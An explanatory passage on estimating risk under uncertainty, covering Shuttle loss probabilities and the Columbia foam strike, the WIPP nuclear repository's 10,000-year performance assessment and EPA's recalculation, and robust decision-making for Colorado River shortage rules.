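The multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose that on 1 flight in 1,000 a fire disables the main supply and both backups together. Each part can still fail as often as before, so tests of single parts would not reveal the problem. But the fire alone destroys 1 flight in 2,000, which makes the true risk about 500 times the calculated one. A third backup would lower the calculated risk to 1 in 100 million but would not change the risk from the fire.

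The Shuttle had failures of this sort. Johnson's chart includes a fuel leak on the ninth flight, in 1983, that started a fire and shut down two power units. In 1999 a short circuit five seconds after lift-off cut power to two of the six computers that controlled the main engines. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), this could have shut down one or two of the three engines. Inspectors traced the fault to damaged insulation, and NASA then separated backup wires from the primary wires they had been bundled with.

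An analyst can add a known shared cause to the tree, but not one that nobody has identified, as critics of the Reactor Safety Study complained.

### How the risk changed

After 30 years of flights, NASA used its latest risk model to estimate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at each stage of the program. Analysts changed the model to match the Shuttle's design at each flight they examined, but kept what they had learned from both accidents. Benjamin and colleagues report a resulting risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. A news story reposted on collectSPACE gives slightly higher risks of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

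The flight record provides a rough check on these numbers, which come from a model. The figures in the news story imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, and NASA lost one Shuttle. If the estimates were right, the chance of one loss or none was about 25 percent, so they could be right, though they may be somewhat high. If they are right, the engineers were also far too optimistic about the early flights. Their estimate of 1 in 100 fits the full record partly because NASA later made the Shuttle safer.

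Experience alone did little to reduce the risk. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 percent. The risk rose by about 80 percent in 1998, when more debris began to hit the Shuttle after NASA followed a federal directive to stop using Freon to apply the fuel tank's insulating foam. That year, a risk assessment of limited scope put the chance of a loss at 1 in 234. Changes after Columbia reduced the risk by another 35 percent, and over the whole programme it fell by almost a factor of ten.

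Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that, just before Challenger, the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown without hindsight. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the assessment would have given about 1 in 50, which is still far more realistic than the managers' figure.

Most of the gap came from the dangers that the two accidents later revealed. In both, one part of the Shuttle damaged another. Hot gas from a booster reached the fuel tank in the first accident, and foam from the tank hit the wing in the second. Analysts who list the ways each component can stop working may miss such cases, because a tank that sheds foam still holds its fuel. Tests of separate components also tend not to reveal them.

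Nuclear reactor accidents have also been more frequent than predicted. The Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Benjamin and colleagues count three in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, roughly four times the predicted rate, and classify only the one at Fukushima as a known kind of risk. They propose that designers of a new system add an allowance for unknown and underrated risks. For an ambitious design built under time and budget pressure, they suggest about four times the calculated risk.

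That correction is sensible for a thorough assessment, but it would not have made the managers' estimate accurate. Adding four times 1 in 100,000 to their original 1 in 100,000 gives 1 in 20,000, which is still far too low.

### The foam strike on Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day. Within days they had estimated the foam's size and speed, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later called these estimates remarkably accurate. They then had to predict the damage before the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere.

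They used a model called Crater, which began as a 1966 equation for the damage that tiny meteoroids would do to Apollo spacecraft. Engineers adapted it between 1979 and 1985 to predict how deeply debris would penetrate the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles:

$$p=\frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here $p$ is the depth of the hole, and $L$, $d$ and $\rho_P$ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. $V$ is its speed towards the surface, and $V^*$ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiment, so there was reason to trust the equation only under conditions like those of the tests.

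Those tests used single tiles and projectiles of at most 3 cubic inches, about the size of a large ice cube. Nothing bigger was tested because nobody believed that bigger debris could hit the Shuttle. The foam that hit Columbia had a volume of about 1,200 cubic inches (20 litres), 400 times that of the largest projectile tested. As with warheads, though, the distance from the tested cases depends on which quantity is measured, and the gap looked much smaller by the equation's stated limits. The foam's speed, density and proportions were all within range, and only its diameter was outside, at 6 inches against a maximum of 2.

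Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this because they regarded Crater as conservative, since it had predicted deeper holes than they found in tests with small projectiles. Crater also did not account for the tile's dense lower layer, which is much stronger than the rest. They judged that the foam had probably not gone through the tile.

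The argument about the lower layer had a fairly good physical basis. The argument from conservatism was weak, because a model that exaggerates the damage from an ice cube may still underestimate the damage from something 400 times as large. The tests had measured the model's error only for small debris. A discrepancy fitted to young plutonium has the same problem.

The foam had hit the front edge of the wing rather than the tiles. This edge consists of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard but brittle material. For these panels the engineers had a similar formula, based on tests with small pieces of ice. It implied that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and in one of their 15 scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they concluded that the panel would survive. Some of them were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody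 analyzed the panels further.

The engineers wanted pictures of the wing from military cameras. NASA asked the Defense Department to prepare to take some, then cancelled the request within 90 minutes. A slide for managers was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Its last lines gave the foam's possible volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests.

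After the accident, the Board had researchers use a gas gun to fire blocks of foam weighing 1.67 pounds (0.76 kg) at real wing panels. A shot at a panel from the Shuttle Discovery made a crack 5.5 inches long, which would probably not have let in enough hot gas to do serious harm. The researchers then tested panel 8, the one the foam had most likely hit in the accident, using a panel that had flown 26 times on Atlantis. The foam struck at 777 feet per second (about 850 km/h) and made a hole roughly 16 by 17 inches (41 by 43 cm).

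Two shots are too few to estimate a probability, and the difference between them shows how much the damage depends on where and how the foam hits. But one hole was enough to refute the belief that foam could not break a panel. The engineers may well have been right, though, that Crater overestimated the danger to the tiles. In the tests, foam fired at a tiled landing-gear door did insignificant damage at angles below 20 degrees, and foam hitting Columbia's door would have arrived at about 5 degrees.

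Unlike a nuclear test, this experiment had always been possible, though it would have used up a few scarce panels. According to Johnson's list, NASA had seen significant damage to the heat shield on nine earlier flights, but each safe landing made the next strike seem less alarming. The Board thought the burden of proof was reversed, since the engineers had to show that Columbia was in danger before they could get the pictures that might have shown it.

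### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg make this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), with a formula that adds the chance of a mistake. Let $f$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, $r$ the risk of disaster if the argument is sound, and $s$ the risk if it is flawed. The overall risk is

$$(1-f)\,r+f\,s$$

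A risk report supplies only $r$.

Take the managers' 1 in 100,000, and suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the argument for it is flawed. If it is flawed, suppose that the risk is 1 in 50, Feynman's figure for mature solid rockets. The risk is then

$$0.95\times 0.00001+0.05\times 0.02\approx 0.00101$$

or about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a claim of 1 in a billion would have led to almost the same answer. The engineers' 1 in 100 hardly changes under the same correction, because it is already large compared with what the correction adds.

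The corrected figure is an average over two possibilities. There is a 95 percent chance that the argument is sound and losses will almost never happen, and a 5 percent chance that it is flawed and every flight has about a 1 in 50 chance of being lost. Together, these give a 3.8 percent chance of two or more losses in 135 flights, instead of one in a million. If the first loss came on the 25th flight, the probability that the argument was flawed would rise from 5 percent to about 98 percent.

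Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might create a black hole or a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for an American collider had put the risk from such matter below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to establish. The collider had run for five years before two researchers found a gap in its safety case. After they repaired the gap, the estimated risk was still very low.

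*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist's spoken estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below $10^{-40}$. An estimate that low mostly reflects confidence in the physics and gives little information about the chance that the physics is wrong.

Weapons scientists have made such mistakes too. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, a bomb with a predicted yield of 4 to 8 megatons produced 15, because the designers' model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

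The two added numbers are themselves guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. With a 1 percent chance of a flaw and a 1 in 1,000 risk if there is one, the managers' figure becomes 1 in 50,000. With a 20 percent chance and a 1 in 10 risk, it becomes 1 in 50. Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values are very unlikely to be available, and that for the Large Hadron Collider nobody has much idea of the risk if the safety argument fails.

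*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares Challenger with the risks of AI, replies that people can't avoid rough expert judgements when they have to choose, since doing nothing is also a choice. Challenger's engineers had no large statistical trials either. This is a good reason to use such guesses, but not to trust the exact result. The record of other rockets at least gave some basis for the Shuttle estimate of 1 in 50. The 5 percent estimate had no such basis, and structured expert elicitation could make it more careful but could not check it.

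The formula is more useful for testing a very low risk estimate than for producing new ones. If the risk is 1 in 50 when the argument is flawed, the chance of a flaw must be below 1 in 2,000 before the managers' 1 in 100,000 makes up most of the total risk. An argument can come closer to that standard if independent teams repeat the calculation or if separate arguments lead to the same conclusion. A later analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three such arguments, each designed to hold if the ones before it failed.

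## A nuclear waste repository: predicting 10,000 years of releases

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a repository for radioactive waste in a bed of salt 655 metres below south-eastern New Mexico. The US Department of Energy (DOE) buries waste from the weapons programme there, mostly clothing, tools, rags, sludge and soil that contain small amounts of plutonium. Salt flows slowly under pressure, so it should close around the waste and seal it in. The site was about 46 percent full in March 2026, according to DOE's *Supplement Analysis for the Proposed Action* (2026).

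Before the first waste arrived at WIPP in 1999, DOE had to show that releases would stay low for 10,000 years. Nobody now alive will see more than the first hundredth of that period, and WIPP will have only one outcome to compare with the prediction, whereas NASA could eventually compare its shuttle risk estimates with 135 flights.

### The legal test

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the rule that WIPP must satisfy. It covers everything that escapes to the air, the land surface, surface water, or rock outside the site's boundary during the 10,000 years after closure. Some radioactive substances are more dangerous than others, so analysts convert the releases to a common unit:

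$$R=\sum_i \frac{Q_i}{L_i}\times\frac{10^6}{C}$$

Here $Q_i$ is the total release of substance $i$ in curies, a unit of radioactivity, and $L_i$ is the limit for that substance. $C$ is the amount of waste in the repository, which was 3.44 million curies in the 1996 calculations. The release limit is $R=1$. For plutonium-239, $L_i$ is 100 curies, so releasing 344 curies of it, about 5.5 kg, would reach the limit by itself.

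DOE must show that the chance of exceeding $R=1$ is less than 1 in 10, and of exceeding $R=10$ less than 1 in 1,000. It must show this with a "reasonable expectation" rather than proof, which, in the rule's words, "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word" over such a long period. DOE must still state a probability, which the weapons laboratories do not do for a nuclear package.

### Futures, models and parameters

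Sandia did the calculation, called a performance assessment. *Conceptual Structure of the 1996 Performance Assessment*, by Helton, Anderson and colleagues, organises it around Kaplan and Garrick's three questions about a risk and adds a fourth about how much confidence to place in the answers.

They begin with a probability space, which is a set of everything that could happen together with a rule for assigning probabilities. Each member of the set is a complete 10,000-year history of the site. After reviewing possible disruptions, the analysts kept only drilling for natural resources, and added potash mining because EPA required it. They write a history with $n$ boreholes as a list:

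$$x_{st}=[t_1,l_1,e_1,b_1,p_1,a_1,\;\ldots,\;t_n,l_n,e_n,b_n,p_n,a_n,\;t_{min}]$$

For each borehole, the list gives the time $t$ and the location $l$. It also gives whether the drill enters a mined-out area ($e$), whether it strikes pressurised brine below the repository ($b$), how the drillers plug the hole afterwards ($p$), and what kind of waste they hit, if any ($a$). The last entry is the time when somebody mines the potash. The subscript stands for "stochastic", the analysts' word for aleatory uncertainty.

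Boreholes and mining occur at random times in these histories. EPA set the chance of mining at 1 in 100 per century, which is a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year. The chance of mining at some point in the 10,000 years is therefore

$$1-e^{-0.0001\times 10{,}000}=1-e^{-1}\approx 63\%$$

The remaining 37 percent of histories contain no mining, although at this rate mining occurs an average of exactly once per history.

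A chain of computer models then calculates the release in each history. EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2022) describes four main release routes, all of which begin with a borehole.

| Route | How waste escapes |
|---|---|
| Cuttings and cavings | The drill brings up waste that it cuts through, along with waste that collapses into the hole |
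| Spallings | Gas at more than 80 times atmospheric pressure forces loose solids up the hole |
| Direct brine release | The same pressure drives contaminated brine to the surface within hours or days |
| Release through the Culebra | Brine rises through a borehole to a layer of rock called the Culebra and flows through it to the site boundary |

The total release is a sum over the routes, but the terms depend on each other. Leaving out the smaller ones, its structure is

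$$f=f_C+f_{SP}(f_B)+f_{DBR}(f_{SP},f_B)+f_{Culebra}(f_B)+\cdots$$

The term $f_B$ is a simulation of how brine and gas move through the repository. Spallings, direct brine releases and flow to the Culebra all depend on it, so a mistake in $f_B$ would affect three of the four main release routes. The fourth, cuttings ($f_C$), does not depend on it.

The models also depend on parameters that nobody knows exactly, such as how easily plutonium dissolves in brine. A second probability space represents this epistemic uncertainty. Helton (1996), in *Computational Structure of a Performance Assessment Involving Stochastic and Subjective Uncertainty*, counts 57 such parameters. The range of possible values spans a factor of 1,000 for the permeability of an old borehole, which determines how easily brine flows through it, and a factor of 200 for the strength of the decayed waste.

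### Two loops and a family of curves

Suppose for a moment that the analysts knew every parameter. They could draw 10,000 histories at random, calculate the release in each, and count how many exceed a given size. If 300 of them exceed half a unit, the chance of exceeding half a unit is 3 percent. In symbols, for a release of size $r$ and a set of parameter values $x_{su}$,

$$P(R>r\mid x_{su})\approx\frac{\text{number of histories with } f(x_{st},x_{su})>r}{10{,}000}$$

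Plotting this chance for every release size gives an exceedance curve, which falls as the release gets larger. The curve meets the legal limits if it is below 10 percent at one unit and below 0.1 percent at ten units.

That is the inner loop. In the outer loop, the analysts choose new parameter values and run the inner loop again, which produces another curve. After many rounds they have a family of curves. The variation along each curve comes from chance, and the spread between curves comes from ignorance of the parameters.

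Suppose, for example, that on average five boreholes hit waste in 10,000 years, and that each releases the same amount. Nobody knows that amount, but experts give a 50 percent probability to 0.02 units, 30 percent to 0.1 units and 20 percent to 0.2 units. The inner loop varies the number of boreholes, and the outer loop varies the amount each releases.

| Release per borehole | Probability | Chance of total above 0.1 | Above 0.5 | Above 1 |
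|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% | 38% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 96% | 38% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 99% | 88% | 38% |
| Mean curve | | 68% | 29% | 8.1% |

Each of the first three rows is an exceedance curve. The last row is their average, weighted by the experts' probabilities. The chance of exceeding ten units is practically zero in every row.

This repository passes because the mean chance of exceeding one unit is 8.1 percent and the limit is 10 percent. But the experts also believe there is a 20 percent probability that the true chance is 38 percent, nearly four times the limit. The rule allows this because DOE has to show compliance only for the mean curve. The mean combines the chance of exceeding one unit with the experts' uncertainty about that chance, which the National Research Council's two warhead scenarios kept separate. EPA also requires DOE to display the whole family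 of curves, so readers can see how many cross the limit.

DOE must also have 95 percent statistical confidence that the mean complies. This confidence accounts only for the error from using a limited sample of parameter sets, so a larger sample would increase it even if the models were wrong.

EPA requires enough curves for a 95 percent chance that the highest one lies above 99 percent of all possible curves. With simple random sampling, that takes about 300 curves. Each curve uses 10,000 histories, so the analysts would need to calculate 3 million releases. The models are far too slow for this, so the analysts run them for representative histories and use those results to construct the other releases.

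They also choose the parameter sets by Latin hypercube sampling. For 100 sets, they divide each parameter's distribution into 100 slices of equal probability, draw one value from each slice, and combine the values of different parameters at random. The resulting sets cover the full range of every parameter, while a simple random sample of 100 could easily miss the extremes of some.

### Drilling by people who do not exist yet

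If nobody drills into the repository, EPA expects no releases, because the salt will isolate the waste. The calculated risk therefore depends on how often people will drill in New Mexico during the next 10,000 years, and no physical law determines that.

EPA dealt with this by requiring DOE to count the deep boreholes drilled in the surrounding Delaware Basin over the past 100 years and assume that drilling continues at that average rate. In 1996 the rate was 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years. Helton applies it to the 0.6285 square kilometres above the waste, which gives about 29 boreholes. He assumes no drilling for the first century, while guards watch the site, and 1 percent of the normal rate for the next 600 years, while warning markers are effective.

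The result is an average of about 27 boreholes, of which 20 percent hit waste. The chance that none hits waste is about 0.4 percent, so drilling into the waste is almost inevitable under the assessment's assumptions. The markers make little difference, since the average would rise by fewer than two boreholes without them.

The assumed drilling rate has risen since 1996 because the basin has become one of the busiest oilfields in the United States and each new application includes the latest wells. EPA found in 2022 that the count still lags behind actual drilling, because DOE classes a new borehole as shallow until it has paperwork on the depth, and most of these boreholes turn out to be deep. EPA asked DOE to reconsider this method for the next application.

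In the small example, doubling the average number of boreholes that hit waste from five to ten raises the mean chance of exceeding one unit from 8 to 31 percent, so the repository fails. WIPP has a larger margin than the repository in the example. Its calculated releases rose between the 2014 and 2019 applications, but partly because of new assumptions about tunnels that DOE had abandoned, so comparing the two applications does not show the effect of drilling alone.

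A fixed rule prevents both DOE and its critics from choosing a drilling rate that suits them. But the rule is a convention rather than a forecast. People may stop drilling for oil within a century or two, or they may drill for something that nobody wants today. WIPP's result is best read as conditional on people continuing to drill at roughly the rate of the past hundred years.

The rules also left DOE some choices. In the model, a borehole with one continuous plug releases nothing later, so predicted releases depend on the share of future boreholes plugged this way. DOE had always estimated that share from plugging records for the whole New Mexico part of the basin. For the 2019 application, it used only records from the area where the government leases land for potash mining, and the assumed share rose from 4 to 40 percent.

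DOE justified the new figure by arguing that WIPP lies inside the potash area, where regulations require continuous plugs. EPA found that the state often waives the requirement where there is no potash worth mining. About 60 percent of the boreholes plugged in the area since 1988 had no continuous plug. In its 1996 application, DOE had reported no economical potash at the repository, so a borehole there would probably qualify for a waiver. EPA rejected the new figure and told DOE to use the old method in future or propose another for approval.

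### EPA's recalculation

EPA recertified the site in May 2022 after running DOE's computer codes with several assumptions changed. The table gives the releases on the mean curve at the two legal probabilities.

| Assumptions | Release with a 1 in 10 chance (limit 1) | Release with a 1 in 1,000 chance (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|
| DOE's 2019 assessment | 0.069 | 0.75 |
| Old method for borehole plugs | 0.079 | 0.90 |
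| Corrected solubility | 0.078 | 1.19 |
| Corrected solubility and colloids | 0.095 | 1.24 |
| Those changes, with plutonium in its more soluble form | 0.117 | 1.52 |
| All of these changes | 0.167 | 1.77 |

The solubility correction fixed errors in DOE's chemical database, where wrong values for one group of compounds had made the calculated concentrations of some dissolved elements, including one form of plutonium, about ten times too low. The final results changed much less, presumably because the drill brings up solid waste whether or not it dissolves easily. EPA thought that DOE's values for colloids, tiny particles that can carry radioactive material through brine, did not reflect the available data.

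The plutonium change concerns DOE's assumption, held since its first application, that half the dissolved plutonium would be in a more soluble form and half in a less soluble one. EPA concluded from newer research that the more soluble form would overwhelmingly dominate. This sub-model improved because scientists could study plutonium's chemistry in a laboratory, although nobody could observe the repository's future.

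Together, the changes multiplied the calculated releases by about 2.4, to roughly a sixth of the limits. EPA argued that the true margin is larger because DOE had deliberately overestimated another effect. DOE's model treated some empty tunnels as open for the full 10,000 years, although the salt will squeeze them shut. In a sixth study, EPA assumed that the tunnels close at once, and the calculated releases were lower than DOE's.

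This is fairly strong evidence that errors of the kind EPA looked for would not reverse the decision. It is weaker evidence about errors in the codes, because EPA used the same codes as DOE. The number of mistakes also calls for some caution. DOE's first application ran to 72,000 pages, according to DOE's *Documents Library By Number*, and an argument that long can contain many undiscovered errors. EPA told DOE to correct the 2019 assessment before using it as a baseline for later comparisons.

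EPA reviews the site about every five years, so it can check the inputs to the prediction long before anyone can check the outcome. According to EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification*, the agency gave DOE up to 32 extra months to resolve outstanding problems and expected the next recertification application by 26 November 2026. Work on that application was under way in 2025, when Los Alamos National Laboratory issued *LANL ACRSP Parameter Recommendations for the CRA-2026 Performance Assessment*. In August 2026 DOE still described the 2019 application as the most recent, and it is unclear whether DOE met the November deadline.

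EPA approved two new disposal areas at the repository in August 2025, according to Radwaste Solutions' *EPA approves expanded waste storage at WIPP* (2025), and DOE has proposed seven more. In a separate dispute, New Mexico is moving to revoke the site's hazardous-waste permit, according to ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026). That permit does not depend on EPA's 10,000-year test.

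### The accident of 2014

WIPP has already released radioactive material, though not in a way the long-term assessment covers. On 14 February 2014 a drum of waste burst underground. It had overheated because workers at Los Alamos had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the nitrate salts in the waste. A small amount of plutonium and americium reached the surface through the ventilation system. DOE stopped burying waste at WIPP for nearly three years.

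The site had then been operating for just under 15 years. DOE's safety analysts classify possible accidents broadly by expected frequency. They expect an "unlikely" accident between once in 100 years and once in 10,000 years, and an "extremely unlikely" one between once in 10,000 years and once in a million years. The most frequent accident in the "unlikely" class has about a 14 percent chance of happening within 15 years. For the most frequent in the "extremely unlikely" class, the chance is 0.15 percent.

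A release after 15 years is therefore hard to reconcile with a total frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. At any frequency below about 1 in 600 per year, the chance of a release within 15 years would have been less than 2.5 percent. But those classes apply to one type of accident at a time. If analysts list 100 types, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, they should expect one of them about once a century. So one release is better evidence against a low estimate for the whole site than against the estimate for any single type of accident. As with the Shuttle, the total also leaves out accidents that nobody thought to list.

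The 10,000-year prediction covers the period after DOE has closed the mine and sealed its shafts, so the accident does not test it. When EPA recertified the site in July 2017, it stated that the decision was not linked to the resumption of disposal. The long-term assessment does depend on accurate records of what the drums contain, and in this case the packing was dangerously wrong. But a few such drums would affect total releases over 10,000 years much less than one drum affected the operating mine.

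The accident did change the repository that the assessment has to describe. Contamination kept workers from maintaining the southern end of the mine, and the roof became unsafe. DOE abandoned one disposal area there and cancelled the barriers it had planned for four others, which is why the 2019 assessment had to include so many empty tunnels. A prediction that starts at closure also assumes that DOE will build the repository as planned, but the 2014 accident, caused by a single drum, changed the plan.

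### Can anyone verify such a model?

In a 1994 paper in *Science*, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. By "verify" they mean showing that a model is true, which is more than engineers mean by the word. They accept that people can prove a statement in a closed system such as mathematics, where every assumption is explicit. But a natural site is open, because scientists never know all its properties or everything that might affect it.

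Geologists measure permeability, for example, in small samples and a limited number of wells, then use the results for kilometres of rock. A single crack between two wells could carry more water than all the sampled rock. The model therefore depends on further assumptions about the unmeasured rock.

Those assumptions make any test of the model ambiguous. If a prediction fails, either the model or one of the assumptions may be wrong. If it succeeds, two errors may have cancelled out, or a quite different model might have predicted the same thing. Concluding that a model is true because its predictions came true is a logical fallacy, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet. Even a model that fits all the observations so far may fail later if the site changes unexpectedly.

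Oreskes and her colleagues think that models can be useful. Agreement with observations can confirm a model to some degree, and a model can show which uncertainties deserve more study. But they object to the word "validated" because it suggests to the public that scientists have established the truth.

In the 2019 WIPP assessment, mistakes in the chemistry made the calculated releases too low, while the treatment of empty tunnels made them too high. These errors could have cancelled, leaving the total about right.

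The French hydrologist Ghislain de Marsily and colleagues, who build such models, answered an earlier version of this argument in 1992. Like Sornette and colleagues, they held that passing tests justifies trust in a model, and said they wanted an engineer's confidence, not certainty. EPA's rule likewise requires a reasonable expectation rather than proof. The two sides disagree less than they seem to on this point, because Oreskes and her colleagues also accept that a model can be confirmed by degrees.

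Another reply is that a safety case can rest on an inaccurate model as long as the model's errors make the site look worse than it is. EPA accepted DOE's treatment of the empty tunnels for this reason, although it found the assumptions "not physically realistic". This method is sound when analysts know which assumptions are pessimistic, but they may not know when several processes interact. For instance, higher gas pressure forces more waste up a borehole, but it also keeps brine from seeping into the repository, which leaves less contaminated brine to escape.

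The best evidence about the undisturbed site is the age of the salt, not a model. The salt is about 250 million years old, and flowing water would have dissolved it long ago, so predicting another 10,000 dry years is a modest extrapolation. Oreskes's argument does little to weaken that prediction. It is a much stronger objection to the calculations of what happens after someone drills into the salt, because there were no boreholes there until the last century.

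## The Colorado River: choosing rules without agreed probabilities

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres (2.2 million hectares) of farmland in seven American states and Mexico. The main rules for sharing shortages on the river were due to expire in 2026, and the US government had to replace them without knowing how much water the river would carry. EPA dealt with a similar unknown at the New Mexico waste repository by writing a drilling rate into its rule. The Colorado planners instead stopped trying to agree on probabilities and looked for rules that would work tolerably well across a wide range of flows.

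The river has two very large reservoirs. Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, receives water from the Upper Basin states of Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming. It releases water to Lake Mead, behind Hoover Dam, which supplies the Lower Basin states of Arizona, California and Nevada. If managers cut deliveries early in a drought, farms and cities may give up water they could have used. If managers wait, the reservoirs may fall so low that the dams cannot generate power or reliably pass water downstream.

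Users have legal rights to more water than the river carries. A 1922 compact between the states and a 1944 treaty with Mexico together allocate 16.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year, or about 20 cubic kilometres. Since 2000 the river has carried about three-quarters of that.

### The known and unknown parts of the problem

The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, simulates the river with a model called the Colorado River Simulation System. RiverWare (2026), whose software runs the model, describes it as central to long-term planning on the river. Most of the model is bookkeeping:

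$$S_{t+1}=S_t+I_t-R_t-E_t$$

The water stored at the end of a month, $S_{t+1}$, is the water stored at the start, $S_t$, plus the inflow $I_t$, minus releases $R_t$ and evaporation $E_t$. A reservoir that starts with 10 maf, receives 0.5, releases 0.7 and loses 0.1 to evaporation ends with 9.7. Operators can check these calculations against measured water levels every month, so the model's reservoir levels are fairly trustworthy, given the inflows and rules.

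The main difficulty is predicting future inflows. Planners measure supply by the "natural flow" at Lees Ferry, just below Glen Canyon Dam, which is the amount of water that would pass there without upstream dams and diversions. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) gives an average of 14.6 million acre-feet a year for 1906 to 2024, 13.0 since 1988 and 12.4 since 2000. Scientists expect a drier future but disagree about how much drier. The bureau began investing heavily in better predictions in 2004 but has seen only limited improvement.

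Future demand is also uncertain because it depends on population growth and how people use water. The bureau addressed part of this uncertainty separately in its *Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) by repeating its tests with different levels of Upper Basin demand.

Earlier planners ran the model with a set of possible flows and reported the percentage of runs in which a reservoir fell too low, as if it were the risk. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), on decision-making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), objects that this percentage depends heavily on which flows are in the set. For example, a set drawn only from 1988 to 2023 has an average flow 11 percent lower than one drawn from the full record. Planners underestimate the danger if the set is too wet and may impose unnecessary cuts if it is too dry.

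### Two policies and three futures

The choice of decision rule can matter more than the forecast. Suppose policy A keeps deliveries high and policy B saves more water in the reservoirs. The table shows their benefits on an agreed scale, and the expected values use probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent for the wet, middling and dry futures.

| Policy | Wet | Middling | Dry | Expected value | Largest regret | At least 50 in every future? |
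|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 0 | 89 | 50 | No |
| B | 80 | 70 | 50 | 77 | 20 | Yes |

Someone who trusts the probabilities would choose A, because its expected value is $0.8\times 100+0.15\times 60+0.05\times 0=89$, against 77 for B.

A policy's regret in a given future is how much less it yields than the best available policy would. In the dry future A yields 0 and B yields 50, so A's regret is 50. B's largest regret is 20, in the wet future, where it yields 20 less than A. The minimax regret rule uses no probabilities. It picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is B.

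B also wins under a satisficing rule, which requires a minimum score rather than the highest one. If an option must yield at least 50 in every future, only B qualifies.

People who reject all three rules may still be able to settle the matter. Suppose that only the wet and dry futures are possible, and that the dry one has probability $p$. Then A has the higher expected value if

$$100(1-p)>80(1-p)+50p$$

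which is true when $p$ is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. Two officials who put the chance of the dry future at 5 and 20 percent disagree by a factor of four, but both should choose A. They need to resolve their disagreement only if their estimates lie on opposite sides of 29 percent. The threshold depends on the other futures as well. If the middling future has a 15 percent probability, the threshold for the dry one falls to about 22 percent.

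### How robust decision making works

Real policies have many settings and could face thousands of possible futures, so analysts need a systematic way to find the futures that matter. Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed one called robust decision making, in which analysts start with a policy and ask what would make it fail. The usual approach is to agree on a forecast first and then choose the best policy for it.

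Analysts simulate each of several candidate policies in many possible futures, including some more extreme than anything on record. They choose these futures to cover the range of plausible conditions, without claiming that all are equally likely. For each policy, they record the futures in which it meets a goal, such as keeping a reservoir above a certain level.

The next step, scenario discovery, is to describe the failures simply enough for people to discuss them. Analysts often use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Bryant and Lempert applied to this task in 2010. If each future is a point on a chart with river flow on one axis and demand on the other, PRIM starts with a box around all the points. It tries cutting a thin slice off each side and keeps the cut that most increases the share of failures among the points inside. It repeats this many times,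 and the analysts choose one of the resulting boxes. The method is called "patient" because each slice is thin, so one bad cut does little harm.

Suppose that a policy fails in 30 of 100 futures.

| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Share of the box that fails | Share of all failures in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 100 | 30 | 30% | 100% |
| Low flow | 40 | 28 | 70% | 93% |
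| Low flow and high demand | 25 | 23 | 92% | 77% |

The smallest box predicts failure most reliably, but it misses seven of the 30 failures. Analysts have to decide how to trade reliability against the number of failures captured, and they usually prefer a box they can describe in a sentence.

They then change the policy to deal with the conditions in the box, perhaps by cutting deliveries sooner, and run it through the futures again. The revised policy usually does worse on some other measure, such as the water it delivers in ordinary years. After several rounds, the analysts have a set of policies with known weaknesses and trade-offs, and the people responsible choose among them.

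### The study of 2012

The bureau first used these methods with RAND in its 2012 study of supply and demand in the whole basin. RAND's analysts, led by David Groves, examined more than 20,000 combinations of river flow, demand and operating rules up to 2060. They found that Lake Mead was likely to fall below 1,000 feet above sea level if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 maf a year and the driest eight years averaged less than 13 maf.

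These conditions were not unusual, since 15 maf was close to the previous century's average. The analysts showed that Lake Mead was in danger even if the future resembled the drier part of the past. They also tested packages of measures such as conservation, water recycling and desalination, which reduced the number of failures but did not prevent them in the driest futures.

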